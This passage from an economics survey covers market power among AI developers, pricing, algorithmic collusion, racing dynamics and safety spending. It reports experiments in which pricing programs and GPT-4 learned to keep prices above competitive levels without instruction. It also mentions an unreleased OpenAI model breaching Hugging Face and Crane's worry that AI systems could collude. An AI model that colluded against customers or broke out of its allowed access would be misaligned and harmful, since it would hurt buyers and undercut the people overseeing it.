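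Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, add that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on problems with checkable answers. Engineers can create these problems without users. Goldstein and Salib allow that user data could matter again if AI had to learn jobs such as an electrician's by giving instructions to people working at real sites.

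The most serious threat to competition is that a developer with better AI can use it to develop the next model faster. Korinek and Vipra warn that the leader could keep extending its lead until it dominated the market, unless progress became too difficult. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests this process has begun.

Faster research does not by itself put the leading developer more months ahead. Suppose a second developer follows the same path as the first, six months behind. The follower gets the same help from AI six months after the leader, so it stays six months behind. But if both progress twice as fast, six months of work produces twice as much progress, and customers will see a larger difference between the two products. The delay grows only if the leader has something the follower cannot get, such as more chips. It could shrink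 if the follower rents the leader's AI for its own research, which gives the leader a reason to keep its best model to itself.

### What helps rivals catch up

Training a new leading model costs far more than matching it later. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the computing power needed to match a given model halves every eight months as methods improve. At that rate, a model that costs 1 billion dollars to train would cost about 350 million to match after one year and 125 million after two. OpenAI spent over 100 million dollars training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over 5 million. That figure excludes the research behind the cheaper training method, but DeepSeek published the method, so others could use it without repeating the research.

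Goldstein and Salib also point out that each further improvement in performance takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a developer with a much smaller budget can still come fairly close to the leader. They compare AI to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months. The first company to reach a city would soon face a competitor that had paid a fraction of the price.

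DeepSeek and several other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the leading developer raised its prices, customers could switch to an open-weight model for any task that model did well enough. The leader therefore has market power mainly over tasks that only its newest model can do. Many companies also use software that sends each request to whichever model suits the task, so they can change suppliers without rebuilding their products.

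Switching AI providers may become harder as AI does more. A company can easily replace a chatbot, but an agent with access to its files, payments and customer records needs security checks and staff who know how to work with it. The OECD expects security concerns to raise the cost of switching and to help large companies that sell AI and security together.

Fast imitation also raises Schumpeter's concern that innovators need time to recover their costs. Goldstein and Salib think the market may be near a good balance, with about four leaders that can charge high prices for a few months before others catch up. They may be right, but they do not measure whether a few months of high prices can fund the next model. They compare a training run of about $1 billion with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion and running costs of perhaps $5 billion. A single training run understates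 the fixed cost, because a developer in a race must keep paying for new models and the experiments behind them. The leading developers were still losing money, which Goldstein and Salib attribute mainly to investment in research and growth.

### Predictions and the record to 2026

In 2023 and 2024, economists and lawyers differed on whether competition among AI developers would last. Korinek and Vipra saw fierce competition but warned that the market might tip, leaving nearly all of it to one or a few developers. Gans (2024) concluded in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* that lasting market power would depend largely on whether firms could buy data from each other. Thibault Schrepel and Alex Pentland were more optimistic. Crane reports that they found in 2023 that efficient models were becoming more important and ever-larger data sets less so. If the gains from size levelled off,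 several developers could coexist. Tucker expected high costs to shape the market only briefly.

So far, those who expected competition to last have been closer to right. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. It also found that the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in about three years. Most kept their place for only a few months. The eight are not equal rivals, because a developer can qualify by selling a modest model very cheaply.

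Market shares have also shifted. According to figures in Korinek and Vipra, products based on OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, including Microsoft's 30%, while Google had 7%. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson 2026) cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that in early 2026 Anthropic had 32% of business use through direct connections to models, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. The two sets of figures measure different things, and the second omits ordinary users of ChatGPT, of whom there were 900 million a week. Even so, OpenAI's early lead did not prevent rivals from winning a large share of the business market.

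New developers with rich backers have managed to enter. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three highest-rated models. Thinking Machines released its first model in July 2026. Other developers have given up. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of training was an important reason for these deals. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, though by then it was known as a companion app, not as a maker of leading general models.

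Open-weight models have stayed fairly close to the leaders. Goldstein and Salib base their figure of a six-month lag on a 2024 article, but in December 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still only months behind. The same lag matters more when progress is faster, so it is less reassuring now than it would have been in 2024.

None of this rules out later tipping. Korinek and Vipra point out that many internet platforms went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before most competitors gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. One would expect a crowded, loss-making market at that early stage. The OECD data also end in April 2026, too early to show much effect from AI-assisted research. There would be better evidence of tipping if a leader raised its prices without losing customers, or if investors stopped funding its trailing competitors.

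### When a developer competes with its own customers

A developer can weaken competition in other markets even when it has rivals. Anthropic sells a programming tool, Claude Code, and also sells access to its models to companies with competing tools, such as Cursor and Replit. It could favour its own tool by giving those companies slower service, lower usage limits or fewer features, a practice economists call foreclosure.

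Suppose a developer earns 10 from each user of its own tool and 3 from each user of a competing tool that runs on its model. It slows the competitor's service, and 100 of the competitor's users leave. If 40 of them switch to the developer's tool, it gains 400 and loses 300. This kind of foreclosure is profitable if more than 30% of the departing users switch to the developer's tool. But if the competitor has 1,000 users and responds by moving them all to another developer's model, the first developer loses 3,000.

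Besanson models this choice for a single developer. The quality of each application is αq + (1 − α)e, where q is the quality of the AI service it receives, e is its maker's effort, and α is how much the AI service matters. Besanson finds that the developer discriminates more when α is high and when its own application is very profitable. It discriminates less when it earns a lot from selling access and when poor service would drive many competitors away. A developer may also treat competitors well until they have built their products around its model, then let their service deteriorate as far as it can without making it worthwhile for them to switch.

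Besanson's estimates for particular companies are unreliable. The paper reports a gap of 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the quality of service for Google's own products and for competitors, but its formula gives at most about 0.08 with the inputs listed for Google. The paper also has no evidence of actual discrimination. Besanson found no public sign as of April 2026 that Anthropic was favouring Claude Code. When developers complained that an Anthropic model had become worse, the company denied deliberately diverting computing power, and Besanson notes that an ordinary shortage could look the same as diversion from outside. An auditor could test for discrimination by sending identical requests, over several months, through an AI company's own product and through the access it sells to others.

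Withholding a model altogether is harder to judge, because there can be good safety reasons for it. In April 2026, Anthropic released one model to all paying customers but limited another, Mythos Preview, to about 12 partners. Mythos was considerably better at cybersecurity tasks. A limit like this can protect the public from misuse, and it can also give a developer and its partners an advantage over everyone else. Besanson would presume that it is legitimate if the developer meets three conditions:

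- It publishes its reason before the limit takes effect.
- It admits everyone with a comparable legitimate need for the model, including its competitors.
- It publishes the technical conditions for a wider release and reviews them regularly.

Besanson judged that Anthropic met these conditions in April 2026, partly because its partners included Google and Microsoft. The second condition is the most useful, because a developer that wanted to shut out competitors would find it the hardest to meet. It is also the easiest to dispute, because including Google and Microsoft does not show that a small security firm with the same need could become a partner. Someone other than the developer would also have to decide whose needs are comparable. A developer could nominally satisfy the third condition by setting requirements for release that it never expects to meet.

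Besanson argues that a developer that withholds a model can keep the resulting advantage for as long as it chooses, but this assumes there is only one developer. A rival a few months behind can end the advantage by releasing a similar model, so competition among developers also limits foreclosure. This may reduce safety, because the rival's release would have the same effect when the first model was being withheld to protect the public.

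### Whether regulation would replace competition

Crane predicts that AI will eventually defeat attempts to keep markets competitive by law. A system that learns to write fire insurance might go on to prevent fires, then to build houses, cars and aircraft. A few giant firms could end up dominating most of the economy. Courts can block a merger, but they cannot easily stop a firm that grows by making far better products. In 1945 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that competition law aimed to preserve small firms "in spite of possible cost". Crane expects voters to lose patience with that aim as the cost rises, and thinks some form of regulation will replace competition law within years or decades.

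This forecast covers the whole economy, not only AI developers, and it depends on the gains from size continuing almost without limit. The growth in the number of developers up to 2026 is evidence against it, but weak evidence because the period is so short. Crane acknowledges that people also thought monopoly was inevitable in the 1890s, when large factories and railways spread, and that courts rejected the argument.

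If one developer took over, the traditional remedy would be to limit its prices to cover costs plus a reasonable profit. In the worked example with a fixed cost of 10, the firm breaks even at a price of about 3.55. It sells 6.45 units, and consumers gain 20.8, compared with 8 under an unregulated monopoly.

The regulator has to know what the costs should be, which is hard when the product keeps changing. Suppose the firm reports that its next model cost 12 to train. The break-even price rises to 4, and the regulator cannot easily tell whether the extra 2 paid for a better model or for waste. The firm has little reason to avoid waste, since it recovers its costs either way. If one model serves hundreds of industries, any division of the training cost among them is partly arbitrary.

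Goldstein and Salib add that the regulator would have to decide what counts as a good product, either by setting standards or by asking firms to bid for a contract. Because leading experts disagree deeply about how to improve AI, Goldstein and Salib think many companies need to make large bets, most of which will fail. Regulation may also outlast the monopoly that justified it. Railways lost much of their power once lorries could carry the same goods, and rules written for the old market can then get in the way of the new one.

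Crane considers making parts of a giant firm compete with each other, but objects that the parts' AI systems might learn to collude and that one owner would still hold all the power. He would rather have the law regulate the goal the firm gives its AI. The law could require the AI to maximise the total gain from the business and divide it among owners, workers and customers by a fixed formula.

In the example, such an AI would charge 2 per unit and sell 8 units, for a total gain of 32. It would recover the fixed cost of 10 through subscriptions, leaving 22 to share. If the formula gave the owners a tenth, they would receive 2.2, and wasting 2 on training would reduce that to 2. This would give them some reason to control costs, which they lack when the regulator approves whatever they spend.

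Crane's argument is weakest where it assumes that people can know an AI's goal because they programmed it. Developers train today's leading models on text, feedback and practice problems, and cannot be sure what goals result. This is one of the dangers that Gan's model addresses. Even an obedient AI would need an estimate of how much customers value a model that did not exist the year before. Its owners would gain by inflating that estimate, and without a competing product, the regulator would have little to compare it with.

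Goldstein and Salib would leave AI developers alone for now even if the industry were a natural monopoly, because they think innovation is currently worth more than the duplicated spending. The OECD warns that acting too early could hamper innovation, but that waiting could let a few firms become impossible to dislodge. It recommends easing new firms' access to data and computing power, making systems work together, and examining partnerships that could shut rivals out. These measures would do less harm than price controls if the market stayed competitive, but would do little to restrain a developer that had already pulled far ahead.

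## Who gains when AI is sold by one firm or by many

Much of the AI that businesses buy does work they used to pay people to do. Its price therefore affects the firms that buy it, their customers and the workers it replaces. Economists have begun to model these groups together, and they disagree about whether expensive AI protects or harms workers.

### A country that imports AI

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that buys all its AI from abroad. The country has two sectors, neither of which exports anything. In one, for example bookkeeping, competing firms offer different versions of a service and can use AI instead of unskilled workers. The other, for example care work, uses no AI and takes in the workers whom bookkeeping firms no longer need.

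A foreign monopolist can charge for AI in two ways. A usage fee applies to every unit a firm produces with AI, so it raises the firm's costs and its prices. An access fee is a fixed sum each firm pays however much it produces. It makes fixed costs harder to cover, so fewer firms enter and customers have less choice.

Suppose customers spend 3,600 on bookkeeping and firms charge one and a half times their unit cost. That leaves 1,200 to cover fixed costs. If each firm's only fixed cost is a domestic licence of 10, the market supports 120 firms. Adding an access fee of 10 per firm reduces that to 60.

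Suppose also that a unit costs 12 to produce without AI. With AI, it takes 4 of skilled labour plus the usage fee. If there is no access fee, firms will accept a usage fee of up to 8. If there is one, they will accept less, because they could avoid both fees by hiring clerks again. The highest usage fee they will accept is

c × (F/(F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − s,

where c is the unit cost without AI, F is the licence, φ (phi) is the access fee and s is the cost of skilled labour. The last term, σ (sigma), measures how readily customers switch between firms, and is 3 here. With an access fee of 10, the highest usage fee is about 4.5.

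The table holds wages and total spending fixed. Its last column adjusts for choice, because customers with fewer firms to choose from need to spend more to be equally satisfied.

| | Usage fee | Access fee | Firms | Price per unit | AI seller's revenue | Customers' cost, allowing for choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 120 | 18 | 0 | 100 |
| Seller sets both fees | 4.5 | 10 | 60 | 12.7 | 1,869 | 100 |
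| Access fee banned | 8 | 0 | 120 | 18 | 1,600 | 100 |
| Usage fee capped at 2 | 2 | 30 | 30 | 9 | 1,700 | 100 |
| Usage fee capped at 2 and access fee banned | 2 | 0 | 120 | 9 | 800 | 50 |

If a regulator limits only one fee, the seller raises the other until firms are again indifferent between AI and clerks. Customers gain nothing, even when the price per unit halves, because having fewer firms to choose from fully offsets the saving. They gain if the regulator limits both fees, or if competing AI sellers push both down.

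The seller's power also depends on how well the country could manage without AI. Athey and Scott Morton warn that a country may lose skills that are costly to rebuild. If nobody trains clerks any more and the cost of working without AI rises from 12 to 15, the seller can raise its usage fee from 8 to 11, even if it charges no access fee.

### When AI makes a whole country poorer

Athey and Scott Morton express the country's welfare with AI, as a multiple of its welfare without AI, as the product of three factors:

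(c/m)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)^(1 + α/(σ − 1)).

Here m is the unit cost with AI, including the usage fee, and α is the share of income that people spend on the sector that uses AI. National income is Y₀ before AI and Y₁ after it. The first factor is the gain from lower costs, the second is the loss of choice, and the third is the effect of the change in income.

If α is one half and bookkeeping also cost 12 a unit before AI arrived, the fees the monopolist chooses make the first factor 1.19 and the second 0.84. Their product is about 1, so welfare depends only on income. Income may well fall, because the fees go abroad and displaced workers earn less. A 5% fall in income would reduce welfare by about 6%.

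If the country owned the AI company, the fees would stay at home, and the loss would be smaller and might disappear. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that their assumption that the fees go abroad is also a useful approximation for a country where AI profits go to a few owners and don't circulate widely. They do not estimate the size of these effects in a real country.

### How workers can lose twice

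Suppose a clerk earns 100 before bookkeeping firms adopt AI. She and many other clerks then move to care work, which pushes the wage there down to 80. If AI is cheap, bookkeeping becomes cheaper, and her cost of living falls by 10%. Her wage then buys as much as about 89 did before. If the AI seller later raises its fees until the cost of living returns to its old level, her wage buys only 80.

A slightly higher fee for AI raises prices without bringing back any jobs, because each firm automates the clerks' work either completely or not at all. A much higher fee would bring the jobs back, but the seller avoids charging that much because it would lose its customers. This differs from the usual case, in which economists expect workers to benefit when the technology that replaced them becomes more expensive, because employers then use less of it and hire more people.

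The second loss is likely but not certain. Higher fees shrink the bookkeeping sector, so some of its skilled workers also move into care. If care homes need skilled and unskilled staff in nearly fixed proportions, more nurses raise demand for assistants, and the former clerks may gain. Both groups lose if they can easily replace each other.

### Tucker's comment

Catherine Tucker wrote the published reply, *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare"* (2025), and explained her thinking in the Technology Policy Institute's podcast *Monetizing AI* (2025). She describes the fear as a "double whammy", in which workers lose their jobs and a monopolist then takes the gains AI should have brought them. She mainly argues that the effect on welfare depends on how AI companies make money.

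Tucker's example is the early web. In the late 1990s, people worried that Microsoft would charge companies such as Disney large sums for a prominent place in its browser's menu of "channels". Those fixed costs would have left fewer companies producing content. Instead, the menus disappeared and advertising paid for much of the web, which made it easier for new producers to enter. If advertisers paid for AI, a monopolist might have no subscription price to raise. But Tucker said in October 2025 that nobody had yet worked out how to fund generative AI well through advertising.

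Tucker's objection is stronger for chatbots than for AI that firms buy to do their work, as in Athey and Scott Morton's model. She agrees that when firms are the buyers, the outcome depends on competition among AI sellers and among the firms that use AI. Advertising can also work like an access fee. If bookkeepers had to pay to appear in a chatbot's answers, small ones might not be able to afford it. People once had the same fear about Microsoft's channels.

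### What a socially minded monopolist would charge

Some AI developers say that they aim to benefit humanity as well as make a profit. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, work out what a monopolist with such aims would charge for AI that can do a particular job. Their rule is

(price − cost)/price = M/ε,

where ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. A firm that wants only profit sets M at 1. Concern for total welfare lowers M, because more people can use AI when its price is close to its cost. Concern for job stability raises M, because expensive AI displaces people more slowly.

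Lehr and Restrepo applied the rule to 525 American occupations. For each one, they assumed that AI could do the job at half the cost of a person and that 4% of workers leave the occupation each year. In the model, AI does the same work as people, so workers who stay have to accept its price. The table sets the original cost of a person's work at 100 and the cost of AI at 50.

| What the AI firm cares about | Price at first | Price in the long run |
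|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 66 | 75 |
| Profit and total welfare | 58 | 60 |
| Profit, welfare, inequality and stability: low-paid jobs | 67 | 60 |
| Profit, welfare, inequality and stability: high-paid jobs | 58 | 60 |

A firm that cared only about profit and stability would at first charge more than the profit-seeker's price of 66, especially for AI that replaces low-paid workers. It would end up charging the same 75, because few workers would be left in the job to protect.

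Expensive AI helps the workers it competes with in this model but not in Athey and Scott Morton's, because firms adopt AI differently in the two. A translator who competes with AI for each document can charge more if AI costs more, but a clerk whose employer has already closed her department gains nothing from a higher AI fee. Workers may therefore benefit from expensive AI while it is spreading through their occupation, then stop benefiting once employers have reorganised around it.

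Even when a high price for AI helps workers, it is an expensive way to help them. By Lehr and Restrepo's formulas, a profit-seeking firm would at first sell about two and a half units of AI work for every unit that people did. Customers would pay the higher price on all the AI work, and most of the extra money would go to the AI firm. Lehr and Restrepo therefore advise socially minded firms to charge close to cost, except perhaps at the very start. They also oppose taxing AI to protect jobs when its seller has a lot of market power, because the high price already slows AI's use.

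Inequality makes little difference to these prices. Cashiers are among the lowest-paid workers in the United States, but the average cashier lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income. Many of the poorest households have no earnings at all, so protecting cashiers' wages does not help them. When Lehr and Restrepo made the firm ten times as concerned about inequality as the American tax system implies, its markup on AI for the lowest-paid jobs rose by about one percentage point.

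The advice to price close to cost is less well supported for highly capable AI, because the model assumes that displaced workers gradually move to work that AI has not disrupted. Such work may not exist if AI can do nearly everything. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, a possible conflict of interest, although pricing close to cost would reduce an AI firm's profits.

Competition would have much the same effect as a monopolist's restraint, without relying on the monopolist's good intentions. If many developers sold equally good AI, its price would fall towards 50 in the example, and so would the pay of workers who stayed in the job. Lehr and Restrepo find that concerns about inequality and stability matter more when suppliers compete more, because no monopolist is holding the price up.

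### Large and small firms that use AI

Cheaper AI could also change which firms survive in the wider economy. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a draft paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models firms of different sizes that must pay a fixed cost before they can use AI. In the model, large firms adopt AI first because they can spread that cost over more sales.

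When AI improves or becomes cheaper, the firms already using it expand, which increases concentration. Some smaller firms also start to use it and win customers back, which reduces concentration. The second effect outweighs the first once about 15% of firms use AI. Firooz and colleagues put American adoption at about 18%, so they expect further adoption to make industries less concentrated.

They also compared growth in AI hiring with changes in concentration across 88 American industries from 2010 to 2018 and 86 from 2019 to 2025. In the earlier period, industries where AI hiring grew faster became more concentrated. In an industry one standard deviation above average in AI hiring growth, the largest firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more than average. In the later period, the difference was 0.1 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

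The later data are consistent with a weakening relationship, but they do not show that AI has started to reduce concentration. The current adoption rate is so close to the estimated turning point that a modest error in either could reverse the forecast. Job advertisements are only a rough measure of AI use, because a firm can rent a model without hiring specialists.

Lower concentration might not lower markups, the amounts by which prices exceed costs. Industries where AI hiring grew faster had larger increases in markups in both periods. In the model, cheaper AI cuts costs for the firms that use it, but they pass on only part of the saving to customers, so average markups keep rising even after smaller firms begin to catch up.

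The forecast also depends on competition among AI developers. The model has many AI producers, and new ones can enter. A monopolist that charged a large access fee, as in Athey and Scott Morton's model, would raise the fixed cost of using AI and could keep smaller firms from adopting it.

### What falling AI prices show

AI is rapidly becoming cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

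*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and attributes this to economic forces as well as better hardware and methods. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* interprets an earlier fall in prices as a sign of more competition and greater efficiency.

Prices alone cannot show how much of the fall is due to competition, because a monopolist would also cut its price as its costs fell. In the long run, Lehr and Restrepo's profit-seeking monopolist always charges one and a half times its cost. If that cost falls 13-fold, so does its price, without any competition. If rivals then forced the price down to cost, it would fall by only another third.

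The cost of a given score falls by 66% a quarter when models first reach it, but by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. But technical progress alone could produce the same pattern if the easiest savings come first.

A reader commenting under the article as Nils Lehr points out that AI companies are losing money, so customers may be paying less than the service costs, with investors covering the difference. Some of the fall in prices could then reverse when investors want a return. The investors' subsidy may itself result from competition, since developers have a reason to sell at a loss while they are competing for customers.

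To separate these causes, researchers would need to know how much developers spend to run each model. They could also look at open-weight models. If ten companies sell access to the same model, its price should be close to the cost of running it, and changes in that price would mostly reflect changes in technology.

The Epoch figures also cover only the cost of answering test questions, which is closer to a usage fee than an access fee. They exclude staff training, security checks and human review of the answers. Another reader's comment suggests that the cost of finished, checked work has fallen much more slowly.

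### Rivals that do not undercut each other

Having several sellers lowers prices only if they try to undercut each other, and pricing software can learn not to. The economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed this in 2020 with simulated firms. In the main experiment, two firms sold similar products that cost 1 to make. Each would charge about 1.47 if they competed and about 1.92 if they acted together as a monopoly.

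Each firm used a simple learning program that chose from 15 prices in every round. The program kept a running estimate of how profitable each price was, given what both firms had charged in the previous round. The programs could not send each other messages, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate, but they settled on high prices. These typically earned the firms 70 to 90% of the extra profit they could have made by acting as a monopoly instead of competing.

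To find out why the prices stayed high, Calvano's team forced one program to cut its price. The other program cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Undercutting was therefore unprofitable, because the extra sales lasted only until the other program reacted. Adding competitors reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In one set of experiments, the programs earned 85% of the extra profit with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

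Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which would be impractical in most real markets. Language models learn much faster. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. They repeated this 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both sets asked the model to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned cooperation. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both, but were lower when the instructions added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

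Some evidence also comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Where two stations competed, their profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. This suggests the software weakened competition, since better demand forecasts should have helped even a station that adopted it alone. Firooz and colleagues also cite research by Adams and others that links AI pricing to higher markups, especially at large firms. However, the firms that chose to adopt such software may have differed from the rest in other ways.

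The experiments are more relevant to established markets, such as petrol, than to today's AI developers, because the simulated firms had stable costs and products and faced no new entrants. If progress slowed and only a few developers remained, their pricing software might learn to keep prices high. It could be difficult to prove that they had broken competition law, because they might not have made any agreement.

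### Cheap AI and lost incomes

Effective competition can lower the price of AI without giving displaced workers an income. In the earlier example, cheap AI raised the buying power of the former clerk's wage from 80 to 89, still below the 100 she started with. If AI could also do care work and her wage fell to 20, her cost of living would have to fall by 80% for her to buy as much as she did at the start. If she could find no paid work, lower prices would help her only if she had savings, benefits or some other income.

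Athey and Scott Morton therefore recommend helping displaced workers as well as restraining AI prices. Governments could pay for training and hire more people in teaching, nursing and care. These jobs would support incomes while people were still needed to do them, but this approach would help less if AI could do that work too.

Competition among AI developers also affects how governments could fund this help. When it pushes prices close to cost, most of the gains go to customers, and governments have little AI profit to tax. They would have to tax spending or other incomes instead, which could be easier if cheap AI had made the country richer. A domestic monopoly would have larger profits to tax, but Athey and Scott Morton warn that concentrated ownership may give its owners the political power to resist such taxes. A country that bought its AI from a foreign monopoly might be worst off,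 because it would pay high prices and have little power to tax the profits.

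## Whether rival developers will restrain themselves

The competitive pressure that keeps AI cheap also puts a developer that slows down at a disadvantage. But a developer might be willing to slow down if it could see its rivals doing the same. Gan's model rules this out because each developer picks one pace and keeps it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time, and find that they may hold back without any agreement or government order.

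### Racing and pacing

At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. At full speed its capability grows by one unit a month. The safety level, meaning the capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, below full speed. Nobody is in danger while both firms stay at or below the safety level. Once either firm passes it, a disaster can strike at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. Pausing does not remove the danger at once, because models above the safety level stay dangerous until it catches up.

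A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by a smaller amount, β, for each unit of its rival's. If both firms advance by one unit, each firm's profit rises by α − β.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies:

- **Racing** means going at full speed whatever happens.
- **Pacing** depends on where the firms stand. Two level firms race up to the safety level and then advance with it at speed g. If they are slightly above it they pause, and if they are far above it they race on. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, and a firm that is ahead chooses when, if ever, to stop and wait.

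Suppose the hazard above the safety level is a constant λ a month, and firms discount later profits at a rate r. For two level firms at the safety level, pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times their current monthly profit. Racing makes profits grow faster but adds the hazard, so it is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)). Pacing is better for both if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the pair gets from going at full speed instead of speed g. If α is 6%, β is 4% and g is one half, this extra growth is 1% a month. Both firms then prefer pacing if the hazard is above 1% a month, which is about an 11% chance of disaster in a year.

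### Why both firms may race anyway

If two firms are level and one always races, the other gains nothing by slowing down. It loses profit, and the danger stays the same because it depends on the more capable firm.

If a firm slightly ahead of its rival is at the safety level and slows to g, both firms stay safe until the rival catches up. This avoids a hazard of λ a month but costs the firm (1 − g)α a month in profit growth, which is 3% in the example. That is more than the pair's 1% cost when both slow down, because each firm then also benefits from its rival's slower progress. Racing therefore remains a stable outcome until the hazard exceeds 3%.

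The table uses a discount rate of 3% a month and gives values in months of current profit.

| Hazard a month | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 67 | 50 | Only racing |
| 2% | 33 | 50 | Either |
| 4% | 20 | 50 | Only pacing |

In the middle row, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If both expect a race, they race, even though both would prefer to pace. If both expect pacing, neither gains by racing, because its rival would quickly race too, leaving it with about 33 instead of 50. The paired players in the race experiment, who tended to copy each other's last choice, may have been in a similar position.

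The hazard in the top row, 0.5% a month, still endangers everyone else, because it adds up to a 45% chance of disaster in ten years. The firms accept it because they discount distant profits and count only their own losses. Developers could therefore fail to restrain themselves even when the danger is far greater than the public would tolerate.

Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier in this model. If g rises to three quarters, the two cutoffs fall from 1% and 3% to 0.5% and 1.5%, so a hazard of 2% is enough to rule out racing. Extra safety work raises the capability that firms can reach safely, so they gain less by going beyond it. In Gan's model, it led developers to speed up. Real safety research probably has both effects. Fudenberg and Koh also show that when danger grows steadily as firms move further above the safety level, racing can persist even if safety advances almost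 as fast as the firms can.

Firms may also fail to restrain themselves if they are already too far ahead of safety. With a hazard of 2%, two evenly matched firms more than about eight units above the safety level would keep racing even under the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety to catch up would take over 16 months. During that time, their profits would not grow and the danger would continue.

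### When rivals cannot see new models

Pacing works because each firm can see when the other speeds up. But developers usually train and test a model for months before releasing it, and rivals may not know what it can do during that time. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between developing a capability and releasing it. A firm that secretly speeds up can use the delay to build a lead, which it keeps even if its rival then races.

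In the example, if the hazard is 2% a month, pacing is sustainable as long as the delay is less than about 29 months. At 1.2%, the limit is about five months, which real developers might well exceed. Above 3%, pacing is sustainable with any delay, but both firms racing is also a possible outcome, because a firm that cannot see its rival slow down cannot respond.

This version of the model assumes that unreleased models are harmless, but an OpenAI model has already disproved this by breaching Hugging Face. Secrecy can therefore hide a dangerous model as well as a developer's lead over its rivals. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who think AI's power is outgrowing human control dangerously fast.

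Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could work inside developers and report on their unreleased models. Each developer would then know that others would soon notice if it sped up. But evidence that reassures rivals may also help them, which is why Anthropic redacted much of what METR found most informative.

The model has only two firms. A third firm that kept racing would make the others' restraint useless, since the most capable AI system determines the danger. If each extra rival reduced a firm's profits in the same way as the first, the middle range would also widen, because firms would gain less by all advancing together but each would have as much reason as before to keep racing.

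### Who pays for safer models

In that model, safety advances at the same speed however much anyone spends on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) instead studies spending on safety, with one provider of an AI model and several competing firms that build on it. The harms are ordinary accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency bears the losses through fines or a damaged reputation. The provider bears none of them directly, but it can charge the agencies more for a safer AI model.

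The provider first chooses its safety spending. It then bargains with each agency over the fee, and each agency decides how much safety work to add. An agency has a target and spends only enough to reach it. If the target is 100 units of safety training data and the provider's work is worth 60 to each agency, each adds 40. If the provider's contribution rises to 80, each agency adds 20, which saves money but makes the chatbots no safer. Safety improves only when the provider contributes more than 100, and by then the agencies spend nothing.

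The provider may spend less on safety than would be best for the whole industry, because bargaining gives it only part of what its safety work saves the agencies. The agencies would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but each negotiates its fee separately.

Competition between the agencies has mixed effects. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Because part of its gain comes from their losses, agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. For five agencies whose services are close substitutes (0.9 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that a small cut in one agency's costs is worth about four times as much to that agency as to the industry.

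But competition also shrinks each agency's sales, so as more agencies enter, each has less to lose and lowers its safety target. The provider's incentive to improve safety grows, because one improvement to its model helps every customer. Adding agencies can therefore reduce safety at first, then increase it once there are so many that the provider does all the safety work.

The provider spends more on safety if it charges a fixed subscription than if it charges for each use, because usage fees make the agencies use the AI less. A ban on fixed access fees might therefore reduce safety spending, even though it kept more firms in business in Athey and Scott Morton's example.

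In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for the safety of the finished chatbots never reduces safety, and raises it if the minimum is above the agencies' target. A minimum for the provider alone may just shift spending from the agencies to the provider. If either rule is too strict, agencies may stop using AI or the provider may leave the market.

The model covers competition among the provider's customers but not among AI developers, and it excludes catastrophes. Excluding catastrophes matters because neither fees nor lost sales would reflect harm to people who had never dealt with the provider or the agencies, unless the law made someone pay.

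### Liability and insurance

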